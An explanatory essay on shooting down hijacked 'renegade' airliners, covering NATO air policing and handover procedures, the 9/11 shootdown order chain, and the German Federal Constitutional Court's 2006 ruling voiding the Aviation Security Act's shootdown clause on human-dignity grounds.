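# Shooting down hijacked aircraft: the renegade rules, the German ruling of 2006, and machine decisions

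## What a renegade aircraft is and why states wrote rules for it

A renegade aircraft is a civil aircraft controlled by people who intend to crash it as a weapon. NATO and its members adopted the term after 11 September 2001, when hijackers flew three airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon and a fourth came down in Pennsylvania. A state can send fighters to shoot down such an aircraft in its airspace, but this kills the passengers and crew, who have no part in the attack, along with the hijackers. Governments, parliaments and constitutional courts have disagreed about whether the law may ever allow this. Germany's parliament allowed it in one clause of a January 2005 statute, but the Federal Constitutional Court declared that clause void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*.

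A renegade aircraft is a civil aircraft that whoever controls it intends to crash into a target, whatever their motive. The drafters of the 2005 statute had terrorists in mind but also, as the Federal Constitutional Court noted, criminals with no political aim and mentally unstable people.

However, neither people on the ground nor a fighter pilot flying alongside can see intentions. *Airspace Security*, an account by the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, of how they guard the country's skies, therefore uses the word more loosely, for any case in which there is a suspicion that someone may misuse a civil aircraft for an attack. The looser usage is understandable but a little dangerous, because it puts the same label on an aircraft being used as a weapon and an airliner with a faulty radio. Officers and ministers only ever deal with suspected renegades, and they learn whether the suspicion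 was right when the flight ends.

### What a renegade aircraft is not

Air policing is the peacetime monitoring of airspace, with fighters on standby to intercept aircraft that break the rules. NATO has organised it over Europe since 1961 and in 2026 merged it into a wider Air Defence posture that also covers drones and cruise missiles. Most incidents the fighter crews handle do not involve renegades.

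Some intruding aircraft are military. On 19 September 2025, three Russian MiG-31 jets spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace and ignored signals from the Italian F-35s that intercepted them, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. A military intruder answers to a foreign government, and everyone on board serves in that government's forces, so shooting it down would kill no bystanders in the air. Interceptors hold back because firing could start a war. RFE/RL (2025), the American-funded broadcaster, describes a high bar for opening fire on crewed Russian aircraft. Many NATO members also reserve the final decision on whether their own jets may fire, so Italian jets might need approval from Rome to shoot down even a drone over Poland.

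Shooting down a drone usually kills nobody in the air, because it has no pilot on board and rarely carries anyone else, though the wreckage may kill someone below. Ten days before the Estonian incident, more than 20 military drones had entered Polish airspace, again by CEPA's count. But JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for the study of air power, points out that air policing staff judge drones by rules of engagement that their predecessors wrote for manned threats. Among other things, staff must decide whether a drone is "acting like a renegade aircraft". Legislators have found drones a much easier subject than manned aircraft, and a 2025 bill in the Bundestag, the German parliament, sought to widen the armed forces' powers against drones.

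The aircraft is far more often an airliner that has lost radio contact. The Bundeswehr reports that German fighters take off for this reason about once or twice a month. In one case, two Eurofighters caught up with a passenger aircraft, used standard visual signals to contact its pilots, and learned that someone in the cockpit had swapped two digits of a radio frequency. The pilots corrected the mistake and the fighters returned to base.

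An Air India flight to London lost contact over Romania, and Hungarian fighters went up to look. Their crews reported that the radio link was back but that they could not see into the cockpit. Because of this and the long silence, a NATO operations centre classified the airliner as a suspected renegade. It kept that classification, which might have led to a decision about destroying it, for its whole passage over Germany. Fighters shadowed it across the country, while German nuclear power stations received a warning and took steps such as partial evacuation. The aircraft had never left its planned course, and it landed at Heathrow as scheduled.

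A conventional hijacking is hard to distinguish from a renegade case because both begin with armed people seizing an occupied airliner and forcing the crew to obey. The difference is the hijackers' aim. A hijacker who demands ransom, asylum or the release of prisoners needs the aircraft intact and the passengers alive to bargain with, while someone who means to crash the aircraft has no reason to negotiate, except perhaps to gain time.

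### From bargaining chip to weapon

Until 2001 the authorities planned for hijackers who wanted to negotiate. The 9/11 Commission (2004), the official American inquiry into the attacks, described the "Common Strategy" that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved for flight crews. Crews were to accommodate the hijackers' demands, land the aircraft safely and leave the rest to the police or the military. One FAA official told the inquiry that suicide "wasn't in the game plan". The strategy was based on scores of hijackings since the 1960s, from which the FAA had concluded that the longer a hijacking went on, the more likely it was to end peacefully.

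Military procedure rested on the same assumption. If the FAA asked for help with a hijacked airliner, fighters were to follow it discreetly from five miles behind, report anything unusual and help with search and rescue if it crashed. The 9/11 Commission found that the protocols did not provide for an intercept. American air defenders had considered that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, and had held exercises on it in the late 1990s. But planners imagined an aircraft coming from abroad, which would leave time to identify it and send up fighters, and they worried mostly that it might carry weapons of mass destruction. They had not recognised the threat of an airliner seized inside the United States and flown into a building.

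The hijackers of 11 September took advantage of what everyone expected of a hijacking. "We are returning to the airport," one of them announced from the cockpit of American Airlines Flight 11, telling those on board that they would be okay if they stayed quiet. The message reached air traffic control. A controller who heard it knew that he had a hijacking but could not tell from it what kind. The air defence sector received its first call nine minutes before the aircraft struck the North Tower, the longest warning the military had for any of the four hijacked aircraft. American leaders issued a shootdown order that morning, but too late to affect any of them.

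About 3,000 people died, and the reasoning behind the Common Strategy no longer held in every case. Patience had been the safe course because delay helped the negotiators, but a renegade aircraft gets closer to its target every minute. The passengers had been the reason for restraint, and now they were on board a weapon that somebody might want to destroy.

Governments first responded on the ground. In December 2002 the European Union adopted common rules on searching aircraft and on screening passengers, staff and baggage. These measures make a hijacking less likely but cannot stop one already under way. NATO meanwhile reviewed its own procedures. A defence ministry official told the Bundestag (2004) that most member states, including Germany, had wanted to deal with renegade aircraft under national responsibility because of the political and legal conditions involved. Although the allies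 shared air surveillance and the interception of unidentified aircraft, they did not want to share the decision to fire on an airliner full of civilians, so each had to work out its own rules.

### Frankfurt, 5 January 2003

A German commission of experts was already working on the matter but had produced no result by Sunday, 5 January 2003. That afternoon, a 31-year-old psychology student threatened a pilot with a gun at the airfield of Babenhausen, south-east of Frankfurt, stole a two-seat Super Dimona motor glider and took off alone. He was soon circling the towers of Frankfurt's banking district. He told air traffic controllers that he would crash into the headquarters of the European Central Bank unless he got a television interview and a telephone call to Baltimore. According to CBS News' *German Hijacking Scare*, he told a German news channel by telephone that he wanted to make the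 American astronaut Judith Resnik famous. She had died in the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

The authorities could not know how much of this to believe. They cleared several skyscrapers, the main railway station and two opera houses, which meant moving thousands of people. Most office towers were nearly empty on a holiday weekend, and the central bank had only about ten staff in the building. The airport, the busiest in continental Europe, stopped its flights. A police helicopter tried to push the glider away from the city while two air force Phantom jets flew back and forth above it.

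According to the Federal Constitutional Court, it became clear after about half an hour that the pilot was a confused man acting alone. He told the news channel that he didn't want to hurt anyone, and at another point that he meant to kill himself by diving into the river Main. The authorities put through his call, and he spoke to Resnik's family, according to The Week's *Skyjacking as homage*. At 5:11 p.m., after about two hours in the air, he landed at Frankfurt airport and let the police arrest him. His gun turned out to be an imitation. In November a judge sent him to a psychiatric unit indefinitely after experts found that he had schizophrenia, according to *Terror Scare Pilot Unfit for Trial* (2003) by DW, Germany's international broadcaster.

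This incident was an odd model for a law about hijacked airliners. The man threatened to use the glider as a weapon, as a renegade would, but he bargained like a conventional hijacker, and the authorities ended the incident in the traditional way, by giving him what he asked for. He was alone on board, so if the air force had fired, the only innocent people at risk would have been those under the falling wreckage. A Defence Ministry spokesman stressed that danger when reporters asked about a shootdown over a built-up area. The spokesman added that once it was known that the glider carried only a pilot and fuel, one could suppose that it would come down on its own.

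The incident exposed confusion about who could have given the order to shoot. DW's *German Air Security Debate Remains Grounded* (2003) reported that officials had confirmed that, in a more serious case, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder would have been responsible for the order, deciding jointly with the defence minister, Peter Struck, and a senior regional politician. Five days later, DW's *Germany Debates Army's Role After Terror Scare* (2003) reported that two military marksmen had been ready to bring the glider down, but Struck had been unable to give them permission because the constitution let the armed forces operate inside the country only against a threatened invasion or after natural disasters and large accidents. The two accounts can hardly both be right, and the fact that DW published both within a week suggests how unsettled the law was.

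Struck concluded that Germany would have to amend its constitution, and the conservative opposition under Angela Merkel agreed, but members of his own Social Democratic Party did not. Their domestic policy spokesman, Dieter Wiefelspütz, argued that the constitution already let the armed forces act against a terrorist attack when the police could not cope. Parliament left the constitution as it was and passed an ordinary statute, the Aviation Security Act of January 2005. The Frankfurt glider that prompted the law had carried only one man, but legislators also had the attacks on New York in mind, and the statute's most drastic clause covered aircraft with innocent people on board.

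### The law a reader needs

States may lawfully kill under the law of armed conflict in war and under the law of policing in peacetime. The law of armed conflict lets soldiers kill enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, and it tolerates civilian deaths near a military target if the expected deaths are not excessive relative to the military advantage. The law of policing lets an officer kill a person to stop that person's attack, but it makes no general allowance for killing bystanders. Hijackers are ordinarily criminals, however many people they mean to kill, so the rules on renegade aircraft belong to peacetime law. The Federal Constitutional Court described the shootdowns it ruled on as operations "outside of a state of war".

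In 1984, after Soviet fighters shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board, the UN aviation agency ICAO added Article 3 bis to the Chicago Convention of 1944 through its *Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation*. Under the article, states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and must not endanger the people on board when they intercept one. The article does not change states' rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence against an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about whether a single hijacked airliner can amount to such an attack.

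The German argument rests on two guarantees in the Basic Law, the country's constitution. One is the right to life in Article 2(2), which parliament may limit by statute under the same paragraph. Without that power, no law could permit a police officer to shoot a hostage-taker. A statute that limits the right to life must still respect the rest of the constitution.

Article 1(1) declares human dignity inviolable and contains no clause allowing limits, so no statute can restrict it. Under Article 79(3), even a constitutional amendment cannot change this principle. The Federal Constitutional Court holds that everyone has dignity in equal measure, whatever their achievements, state of mind or remaining lifespan, and that nobody can lose it. To decide whether the state has violated it, German judges use the object formula, which says that the state may not treat a person as a mere object.

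Parliament can therefore authorise shooting down an occupied aircraft, under strict conditions, if doing so takes the passengers' lives but does not also violate their dignity. If it does violate their dignity, parliament cannot authorise it, however many people on the ground it would save.

Article 1(1) obliges the state to protect dignity as well as to respect it, and the court derives from this a duty to defend every person's life against unlawful attack. People in the threatened tower can invoke that duty, and so can the passengers. If the state fires, it kills the passengers itself, but if it doesn't, it may fail to protect the people in the tower from the hijackers. This raises the questions of whether the state may kill innocent passengers to save others, and whether that decision may be made by a minister, a whole cabinet, the fighter pilot, or software that selects the aircraft and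 fires without a human approving the shot.

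## How air policing works and who takes over when a civil aircraft is suspect

Few cases involving suspect airliners reach a government minister. Air traffic controllers notice the aircraft, NATO sends fighters to inspect it, and the matter usually ends when the pilots correct a radio setting. If the inspection doesn't resolve the matter, NATO hands command of the fighters to the state the aircraft is flying over, which decides what they do next. By then, less time remains to stop the aircraft.

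### From a silent radio to a fighter alongside

In normal flight, an airliner's pilots talk to a controller, and its transponder, a small radio transmitter, sends a code that links the aircraft to a flight plan. If the transponder stops transmitting, radar still picks up an echo, but the echo gives neither identity nor altitude. The hijackers of 11 September switched off the transponders on three of the four airliners. The 9/11 Commission found that American controllers relied heavily on transponder signals and did not usually display the bare echoes, so they had to change their screen settings to look for the missing aircraft.

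Losing radio contact is more common. Germany's airspace has more than 80 sectors, and pilots change frequency when they cross from one to the next. If a pilot selects the wrong frequency, the new controller tries every way of reaching the aircraft from the ground. Within five minutes, according to the Bundeswehr, the watch supervisor passes the case to the National Air Security Centre, a joint office of several German agencies. The air force also monitors the airspace from two radar control centres, which combine data from 18 military radars and more than 50 civil ones. Their crews have two minutes to identify an aircraft after detecting it over Germany.

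Reports of an unexplained aircraft also go to one of NATO's Combined Air Operations Centres. The centre at Uedem, near the Dutch border, covers the airspace north of the Alps, and the one at Torrejón, near Madrid, covers the airspace south of them. NATO now lists a third centre at Bodø in Norway for the Nordic countries and the Arctic. According to Carli's *NATO Defensive Procedure*, the centre's commander decides whether to launch fighters, which stand ready around the clock to take off within minutes. Germany keeps two pairs of Eurofighters on alert, normally one at Wittmund in the north and one at Neuburg on the Danube.

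Fighters can be launched simply because an aircraft does not answer its radio. In 2026 an Israeli Airbus flying from Tel Aviv to Prague did not answer controllers over Hungary. NATO's operations centre ordered the highest level of alert and two Hungarian Gripen fighters took off, Daily News Hungary reported.

A controller on the ground guides the fighters towards the airliner from behind. The lead fighter then moves up on the left, slightly above and ahead, where the airliner's captain can see it, and comes only as close as it needs to for eye contact. By international convention, the lead fighter rocks its wings to mean "follow me", and the airliner's pilot rocks the airliner's wings to agree. If the crew can explain themselves, the fighters break away. Otherwise they escort the airliner to an airfield or out of the airspace.

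### The handover

The Bundeswehr calls an airliner that has merely lost contact a COMLOSS, and NATO normally stays in charge of the fighters beside it. Once the airliner becomes a suspected renegade, Germany takes its fighters back from NATO through a procedure called "Revoke Transfer of Authority". In the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2010), the record of its sittings, a defence ministry official explains that the two pairs of alert fighters are permanently under NATO but also available for national renegade missions. The pilots, jets and ground controller stay the same after the handover, but the controller now passes on orders from the National Air Security Centre.

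That centre is on the Lower Rhine, close to NATO's own at Uedem. The Federal Constitutional Court dates its start to 1 October 2003, although the Bundeswehr gives July. Germany set it up after the attacks of 11 September and the Frankfurt glider incident, partly because the police are responsible for criminal threats in the air as well as on the ground but, as the Bavarian government points out, have no aircraft that could counter an airborne one. Air force officers, federal police, air traffic controllers and civil protection officials therefore work in the centre together around the clock. They coordinate protection on the ground and supply politicians with information, but they do not decide whether to use force. According to a Bundeswehr reply to an information request, the centre's current name also includes security in space.

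Published accounts differ on what triggers the handover. Carli refers to a proven hijacking. The Federal Constitutional Court says that German authorities become responsible once either NATO or the German centre has categorised an aircraft as a renegade, and for the Bundeswehr suspicion is enough. The lowest threshold must be the one used in practice, because a hijacking could seldom be proved before the aircraft reached its target. With that threshold, a NATO officer's classification can make a national government responsible for an airliner within minutes, on evidence the government has not yet seen.

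NATO had classified the Air India flight to London as a suspected renegade. Czech fighters escorted it to the German border, where the pair from Neuburg took over, and Belgian fighters met it on the far side. Germany is roughly 450 km wide at that latitude, so an airliner crosses it in a little over half an hour. Under the handover rule, the power to decide about the aircraft passed from state to state along the route, and the law that applied to a shootdown order changed at each border.

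The reluctance to share the decision to fire extends beyond NATO. Austria, which is not a NATO member, has an agreement on pursuing suspect aircraft across borders. A member of the Austrian Parliament (2024) complained in debate that the agreement covers only non-military threats and rules out any use of weapons.

The handover is simplest when the state whose airspace is involved also owns the fighters. Slovenia, however, relies on Hungarian and Italian jets, Luxembourg on Belgian and Dutch ones, and the Baltic states on allies who rotate every four months. These states can take over the decision, but a foreign crew must carry it out, and that crew's government may have set limits on what its aircraft do. A German crew on rotation in Lithuania might be ordered to shoot down an occupied airliner, even though no German minister could lawfully give that order.

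### Russian jets and stray drones

NATO keeps command when the intruder is military. In *NATO Air Policing Against Unmanned Aircraft*, García Servert (2017) writes from the viewpoint of the Torrejón centre, which he commanded, that national authorities handle an aircraft acting like a renegade, while NATO may send fighters against one that is strictly military. Who takes charge therefore depends on how the aircraft is classified, which is decided before anyone has established how dangerous it is.

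The North Atlantic Council, in which all 32 members must agree, sets the rules for firing on each NATO mission, and the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, an American general, carries them out. The rules are secret. Many members keep the final decision on whether their own jets fire, while others leave it to the NATO commander (Jozwiak, 2025, *As NATO Mulls Response To Trespassing Russian Warplanes*). NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said the considerations include the intruder's intent and armament, and the risk to forces, civilians or infrastructure (European Pravda, 2025, *Rutte outlines whether NATO will shoot down Russian intruding aircraft*). NATO saw no immediate threat in the three MiGs over Estonia, so its fighters escorted them out.

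The legal consequences of ignoring an order to leave a state's airspace depend on the type of aircraft. Just Security's *Legally Available Options in Response to Russia’s Penetrations of NATO Airspace* (2025) argues that the Estonian intrusion could reasonably count as an unfolding armed attack. In such a case, if an armed combat aircraft ignores a demand to leave immediately, that generally establishes the necessity a state needs to fire in self-defence. A state needs less justification under its domestic law to destroy drones, because they have no right to life. An airliner that ignores the same demand most likely has a radio fault, and Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention protects its passengers whatever the pilot does.

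NATO launched Eastern Sentry in September 2025, after the drones entered Poland. The operation brought more fighters, surveillance aircraft, tankers and ground-based air defences to the eastern flank, but left those national reservations in place. The allies made a larger change at the Ankara summit of July 2026, when they agreed to turn Baltic air policing into an air defence mission. By then the mission's fighters had opened fire for the first time in 22 years, on suspected stray Ukrainian drones over Estonia and Latvia, as Sytas reported for Reuters. The change took effect in August, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August* (2026), and in September Italian jets shot down a probably Russian drone over Lithuania.

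Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*, a defence newsletter's analysis, describes the change as moving the authority to fire from national capitals to the NATO commander, who delegates it through Uedem to the pilot. Estonia's defence minister said that once crews have identified a threat and ruled out danger to bystanders, "there are no longer any restrictions preventing the pilot from pressing the button". This slightly overstates the change, because members may still attach conditions to their jets, as the newsletter notes, and Latvia's defence minister had already attributed the June shot to NATO's command before the summit.

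The announcements do not change the old arrangement for civil aircraft. The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna in Ankara* (2026) presents the new mission as a defence against aerial attacks, including by drones, and does not mention hijacked airliners. NATO's description from October 2026 still lists helping civil aircraft that have lost contact among the fighters' tasks. The allies have thus cut the time for consultation in cases where a mistake would usually destroy a machine, but not for airliners, where it could kill a few hundred people.

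### Seven and a half minutes

An airliner flying at 800 km/h covers about 13 km a minute. If it becomes suspect 100 km from its target, the authorities have seven and a half minutes to launch fighters, identify the aircraft, consult and give an order.

The published times do not fit into that. The Bundeswehr's statement that its alert fighters can be anywhere in German airspace "within a few minutes" is optimistic. Neuburg is about 240 km from Frankfurt, and a fighter averaging 1,500 km/h, well above the speed of sound, needs more than nine minutes to get there. Take-off adds to this. According to the 9/11 Commission, fighters at Otis, a base in Massachusetts, were airborne seven minutes after the order to launch, with their crews already at battle stations. The table adds up these times for an airliner heading for Frankfurt.

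| Step | Time | Distance the airliner covers |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers try to restore radio contact | up to 5 min | up to 67 km |
| Fighters take off after the order to launch | 7 min | 93 km |
| Fighters fly from Neuburg to Frankfurt | about 9.5 min | about 127 km |
| Total | about 21.5 min | about 287 km |

By this point the fighters have only just arrived. Nobody has yet looked into the cockpit, signalled to the pilot, fired a warning shot or told a minister what the crews saw.

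Some of the steps can overlap. On 11 September Major General Larry Arnold, who commanded air defence over the continental United States, told a subordinate asking for permission to launch, "go ahead and scramble them, and we'll get authorities later". Ministers can join a call while the fighters are still climbing. But a minister who wants a pilot's description of the airliner has to wait until the pilot reaches it.

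The procedure therefore works best for an aircraft that becomes suspect far away. The Air India flight had fighters alongside long before it reached Germany, and ministers would have had the whole crossing to confer. An airliner seized just after take-off from Frankfurt would be about 12 km from the banking district, or two minutes at half its cruising speed, which is too little time for fighters to reach it or for ministers to confer by telephone. Between these extremes, officials can gain time only by deciding some things in advance or by letting someone closer to the aircraft decide.

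### How the order travelled on 11 September 2001

Before 2001, American practice reserved shootdown orders for the president and the secretary of defense. On the morning of the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush and his defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, first spoke shortly after 10:00 and did not discuss shooting down aircraft. Vice President Dick Cheney handled the question from a shelter at the White House, where he reached the conference room at about 9:58. He recalled telephoning Bush soon afterward to ask what the fighters over Washington should do if an airliner refused to turn away. Both men told the 9/11 Commission that Bush had approved shooting. The Commission found no written record of the call, even in the notes taken by people around Cheney.

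At 10:02 people in the shelter began to receive reports of an aircraft heading for Washington. This was United 93, which crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03 while its passengers were fighting the hijackers. The reports continued, apparently because they were based on a display of the aircraft's projected path. Between 10:10 and 10:15 a military aide told Cheney that the aircraft was 80 miles away and asked for authority to engage it. Cheney gave it "in about the time it takes a batter to decide to swing", according to his chief of staff. United 93 had crashed at least seven minutes earlier. The aide returned to say that the aircraft was 60 miles away, and Cheney again gave authority. The White House deputy chief of staff, Joshua Bolten, then suggested checking with the president, and Bush confirmed the order in a call that began at 10:18.

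The order changed as it passed down the chain of command. Between 10:14 and 10:19, an officer at the White House repeatedly told the Pentagon's command centre that fighters could engage inbound aircraft if they could verify that hijackers had control. At 10:31, Arnold had his staff send an instant message that cleared crews to shoot down "tracks of interest" if they did not respond. The second condition was much looser and, read literally, would have covered an airliner that failed to respond because two digits of its radio frequency had been swapped.

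The message reached the air defence sector responsible for New York and Washington but not the pilots. The sector's commander did not pass it on because he was unaware of its ramifications, and two of his senior officers held it back because they were unsure how the pilots should act on it. The pilots received only an instruction to "ID type and tail", meaning that they should identify the aircraft's type and tail number. At 10:39 Cheney told Rumsfeld that the fighters had the order and that he understood they had already shot down a couple of aircraft, but the pilots had neither received the order nor shot down any aircraft.

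If the passengers had not intervened, this delay would probably have allowed United 93 to reach Washington. The Commission estimated that it would have arrived between 10:13 and 10:23. At 10:10 the pilots over the city were told they had "negative clearance to shoot", and the authorisation did not reach their sector until 10:31. Air defence commanders maintained that they would have stopped the airliner anyway. The Commission doubted this, with good reason given its timeline. But the officers who held the order back look less negligent in light of another report, at about 10:30, of a hijacked aircraft only a few miles away. Cheney authorised an attack on that aircraft too, and it was later found to be a medical helicopter.

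One group of pilots did have permission to fire. General David Wherley, who commanded an Air National Guard wing at Andrews, outside Washington, had heard secondhand that the Secret Service wanted fighters in the air. He called and reached an agent who was relaying instructions from a colleague at the White House, who said they came from Cheney. Wherley turned them into a "weapons free" order, which leaves the decision to shoot to the lead pilot, and gave it to the crews who took off from 10:42. By 10:45 fighters under two different sets of rules were circling the capital. Bush and Cheney told the Commission that they had not known the Andrews jets were there.

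## The German law of 2005 and the ruling that voided it

After the confusion of 11 September, the German government wanted to settle its procedure in advance. Its draft statute of January 2004 was meant to create "quick and efficient mechanisms for information gathering and decision", as quoted in *Aerial Security Law*, an American case note. The Bundestag passed the Aviation Security Act that June, and in September it overrode an objection from the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. President Horst Köhler doubted that the Act was constitutional but signed it anyway, according to Lepsius (2006), in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft*. The Act took effect on 15 January 2005, and its most drastic clause was struck down thirteen months later.

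### The ladder in sections 13 to 15

Section 13 of the *Act on the Reorganisation of Aviation Security Tasks* (2005) let the armed forces support the police of the Länder, Germany's federal states, when a serious incident in the air gave reason to expect an "especially grave accident". The judges later read this constitutional term to include deliberate crashes. Sections 14 and 15 set out the permitted measures in escalating order, and the Act also determined who could order each of them.

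| Provision | What the armed forces could do | Who could order it |
|---|---|---|
| Section 15(1) | Check the aircraft, warn it and reroute it | The head of the air force, under a general authorisation from the defence minister |
| Section 14(1) | Force it off course, force it to land, threaten to use weapons, fire warning shots | The defence minister, or the head of the air force if the minister had authorised this |
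| Section 14(3) | Use weapons directly against it | Only the defence minister, or the cabinet member deputising for the minister |

Fighter crews could force an aircraft off course or fire a warning shot only after they had checked it and had tried and failed to warn and reroute it. They had to choose the measure likely to do the least harm and stop once it had served its purpose. An air force general could order measures up to warning shots without asking the minister for permission, but had to tell the minister at once about any situation that might lead to such measures or stronger ones.

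Section 14(3), the shootdown clause, set two conditions in a single sentence. The circumstances had to require the assumption that someone meant to use the aircraft against human lives, and shooting had to be the only means of averting the present danger. The government's explanatory memorandum added that the aircraft itself had to be the weapon, so a hijacked aircraft that was only carrying gunmen to their target would not have qualified.

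The German text of the Act is clearer than its English translations about how sure the minister had to be. One translation uses "circumstances suggest", which would set a low threshold for shooting down a plane with hundreds of people aboard. The court's own translation uses "it must be assumed", which is closer to the German. The federal government told the judges that the clause required the greatest possible certainty.

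The drafters did not say how many lives a shootdown had to save, or whether the minister could order one when innocent people were on board. Section 21 stated in general terms that the Act restricted the right to life. Members of the coalition that passed the Act disagreed about what it meant.

### The complaint

Burkhard Hirsch, a lawyer and former vice-president of the Bundestag, and five others challenged the clause in the Federal Constitutional Court. The six were four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain, according to the court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006). They argued that the state may not kill people on the grounds that they are fewer than those it hopes to save.

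The six complainants could challenge the Act even though it had never been used against them. Under German law, a person who challenges a statute directly, rather than an official act based on it, must show that the statute affects them personally, at present and directly. The six said that they often flew for work and for private reasons, and the Federal Constitutional Court found this credible and sufficient. The judges also thought it unreasonable to expect people to wait until they were victims of an actual order. They refused to hear the claim that the whole Act needed the Bundesrat's consent, because the complainants had not specified which of its provisions made this necessary.

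Ordinary passengers would also have had no grounds for complaint if the clause did not cover aircraft with innocent people on board. The Greens, the junior partner in the coalition that had passed the Act, told the court that they had agreed to the clause on that understanding, and that the state could at most shoot down an aircraft carrying only the attackers. The judges found no such limit in the wording. The explanatory memorandum mentioned the danger to people on board without separating perpetrators from victims, and most of the Bundestag's representatives conceded at the hearing that the clause covered innocent passengers, at least in theory.

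The full judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court (2006) lists who gave evidence, in writing or at the hearing of 9 November 2005. The Bundestag and the federal government defended the clause. The states of Bavaria and Hesse opposed it because of the powers it gave the armed forces, but argued that human dignity did not rule out every shootdown of an airliner. The Cockpit Association and the flight attendants' union UFO, whose members would be among those killed, also opposed it. Their evidence persuaded the judges that a minister would usually have to act on suspicion. The German Armed Forces Association complained that the clause gave no criteria for weighing some lives against others and left soldiers in conflict between their orders and their conscience. Air traffic controllers and fighter crews also testified, mainly about how the procedure would work.

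### The dignity argument

Eight judges gave their ruling on 15 February 2006. Their reasoning about the passengers comes down to five steps:

1. Human life is the vital basis of human dignity, so a statute that limits the right to life must also respect dignity.
2. The state may not treat a person as a mere object, which it does if its treatment fundamentally calls into question the person's standing as a subject with rights.
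3. The passengers and crew of a renegade aircraft are trapped. They cannot influence what the hijackers do, and they cannot avoid what the state does either.
4. If the state shoots the aircraft down, it kills them as a means to save others and so treats them as mere objects.
5. Therefore no statute may permit it.

Parliament can limit the right to life, but not in a way that violates human dignity. Lepsius, a professor of public law, thought the judges had in practice separated life from dignity, since in his reading they could have decided the case on dignity alone. He welcomed this, because German courts had run into difficulties over abortion and embryo research by treating every question of life as a question of dignity. Ladiges disagreed in *Comment*, a reply in the same journal, and the wording of the judgment supports him. He pointed out that the judges had never examined dignity by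 itself. They held that the clause infringed the right to life because killing innocent people in this way would violate their dignity.

The Bundestag's lawyers disputed that the state degrades the passengers. They argued that the hijackers had already turned the passengers into instruments and that the state was only reacting. In their view, the state would come close to violating dignity only if it expressed contempt for the worth of the people on board, and a legislature struggling with a desperate situation did not. The judges answered that both the hijackers and the state treated the passengers as objects. They asked whether the state showed the passengers the respect due to every person, which a minister can fail to do even while feeling only regret. This test is stricter than the Bundestag's, which the clause would probably have passed.

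The claim that the state uses the passengers' deaths as a means is harder to defend. The air force needs to destroy the aircraft, but it does not need anyone in the cabin to die and would prefer the airliner to be empty. Someone who pushes a bystander in front of a runaway vehicle to stop it uses the bystander's body, whereas the fighter pilot makes no use of the passengers. But the judges also put the point in a way that does not depend on this claim. They objected that the state disposes unilaterally of the lives of people who are themselves victims and entitled to its protection. The passengers did nothing to bring about the attack and can do nothing to stop it, and the minister decides that they will die because others matter more at that moment. A critic of the ruling has to explain why that is compatible with the passengers' rights, whether or not "means" is the right word.

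The court's conclusion concerns what a statute may authorise, so some defenders of the ruling read it narrowly. Dorf on Law's *Defending the Indefensible* (2006), a post on an American law blog, argued that officials do have the power to bring down an airliner in such dire circumstances, and that the wrong lay in writing it into a statute. On this view, an official who gives the order should face her own conscience and the consequences, without a statute to cite in her defence. The position is attractive, but it is a doubtful account of the judgment. The judges said that the operation itself denied the passengers' status as subjects, and they refused to let the state's duty to protect people on the ground justify it, so it is hard to see where an unwritten power would come from.

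The judges could have voided the clause without ruling on dignity because, as Lepsius observed, it also exceeded the federation's powers. But parliament could then have amended the constitution, as the opposition had proposed several times, and passed the same clause again. The ruling on dignity, which no amendment can override, prevented parliament from doing this for occupied aircraft. Lepsius described the effect as denying parliament the right to make tragic choices.

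### The object formula and its critics

The idea that a person is not a mere object goes back to Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* of 1785, he wrote that we must never treat others merely as means but always also as ends. He also wrote that a thing with a price can be replaced by something equivalent, while a being with dignity is above all price. Mathias Hong, in Verfassungsblog's *Immanuel Kant’s 300th Birthday, Human Dignity, and the German Constitution* (2024), explains that the politicians who drafted the Basic Law in 1948 and 1949 knew these phrases from their general education and drew on them without adopting Kant's system. Unlike Kant, they could not make dignity depend on a capacity for autonomy, because they regarded the Nazi murders of mentally disabled people as a model case of violated dignity. Passengers who have lost all control over their situation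 therefore keep their full dignity.

The object formula derives from Kant less directly than German lawyers sometimes suggest. *On the Dignity of Man in Kant* (von der Pfordten, 2009) notes that the *Groundwork* does not attach dignity to the formula about means and ends. The jurist Günter Dürig gave the object formula its classic form in 1956, when he wrote that dignity is violated when an actual human being is degraded to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. The last phrase fits the aircraft case best, because offsetting lives makes each passenger a unit the state can exchange for another.

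The Federal Constitutional Court took up the formula in 1969, in a case about a compulsory household survey, and held that making a person a mere object in the state contradicts human dignity. It qualified this a year later in a wiretapping case. According to *Zum Menschenwuerdesatz des Grundgesetzes* (2017), the court reasoned that people are often objects of social conditions and of the law, so being an object in some sense does not by itself violate dignity. The judges cited both decisions in their 2006 ruling.

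The best-known criticism of Dürig's formula is that it is empty. In the FAZ essay *Grosse Wuerde kleine Muenze* (2001), the constitutional lawyer Horst Dreier called it a tautology, since it amounts to saying that dignity is violated when someone is degraded. He also asked whether political and social life can avoid treating people as objects. Tax offices, conscription boards and prisons do so every day. Another criticism is that anyone can appeal to dignity. In *Die versprochene Menschenwürde* (1993), Hofmann observed that in arguments over abortion one side invokes it for the mother's self-determination and the other for the embryo's life. Here, too, the people in the tower could claim dignity against the people in the aircraft.

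Defenders of the formula reply that it works better as a way to identify violations. Judges need not define dignity in general, only recognise particular kinds of treatment that are incompatible with it, and the court has said since 1970 that they must do this case by case. Enders (2010), in *The Right to have Rights*, argues more precisely that dignity means each person holds rights before the state grants any, and that someone without rights would be a mere object of other people's arbitrary will. This answers Dreier's worry about the taxpayer and the prisoner. Both must put up with a great deal from the state, but they keep their legal standing and can go to court. A passenger on an aircraft that the minister has ordered destroyed has no legal remedy before being killed. Enders warns lawyers against using dignity to solve every constitutional problem, and he counts the 2006 ruling among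 the major decisions in which it served as an absolute barrier.

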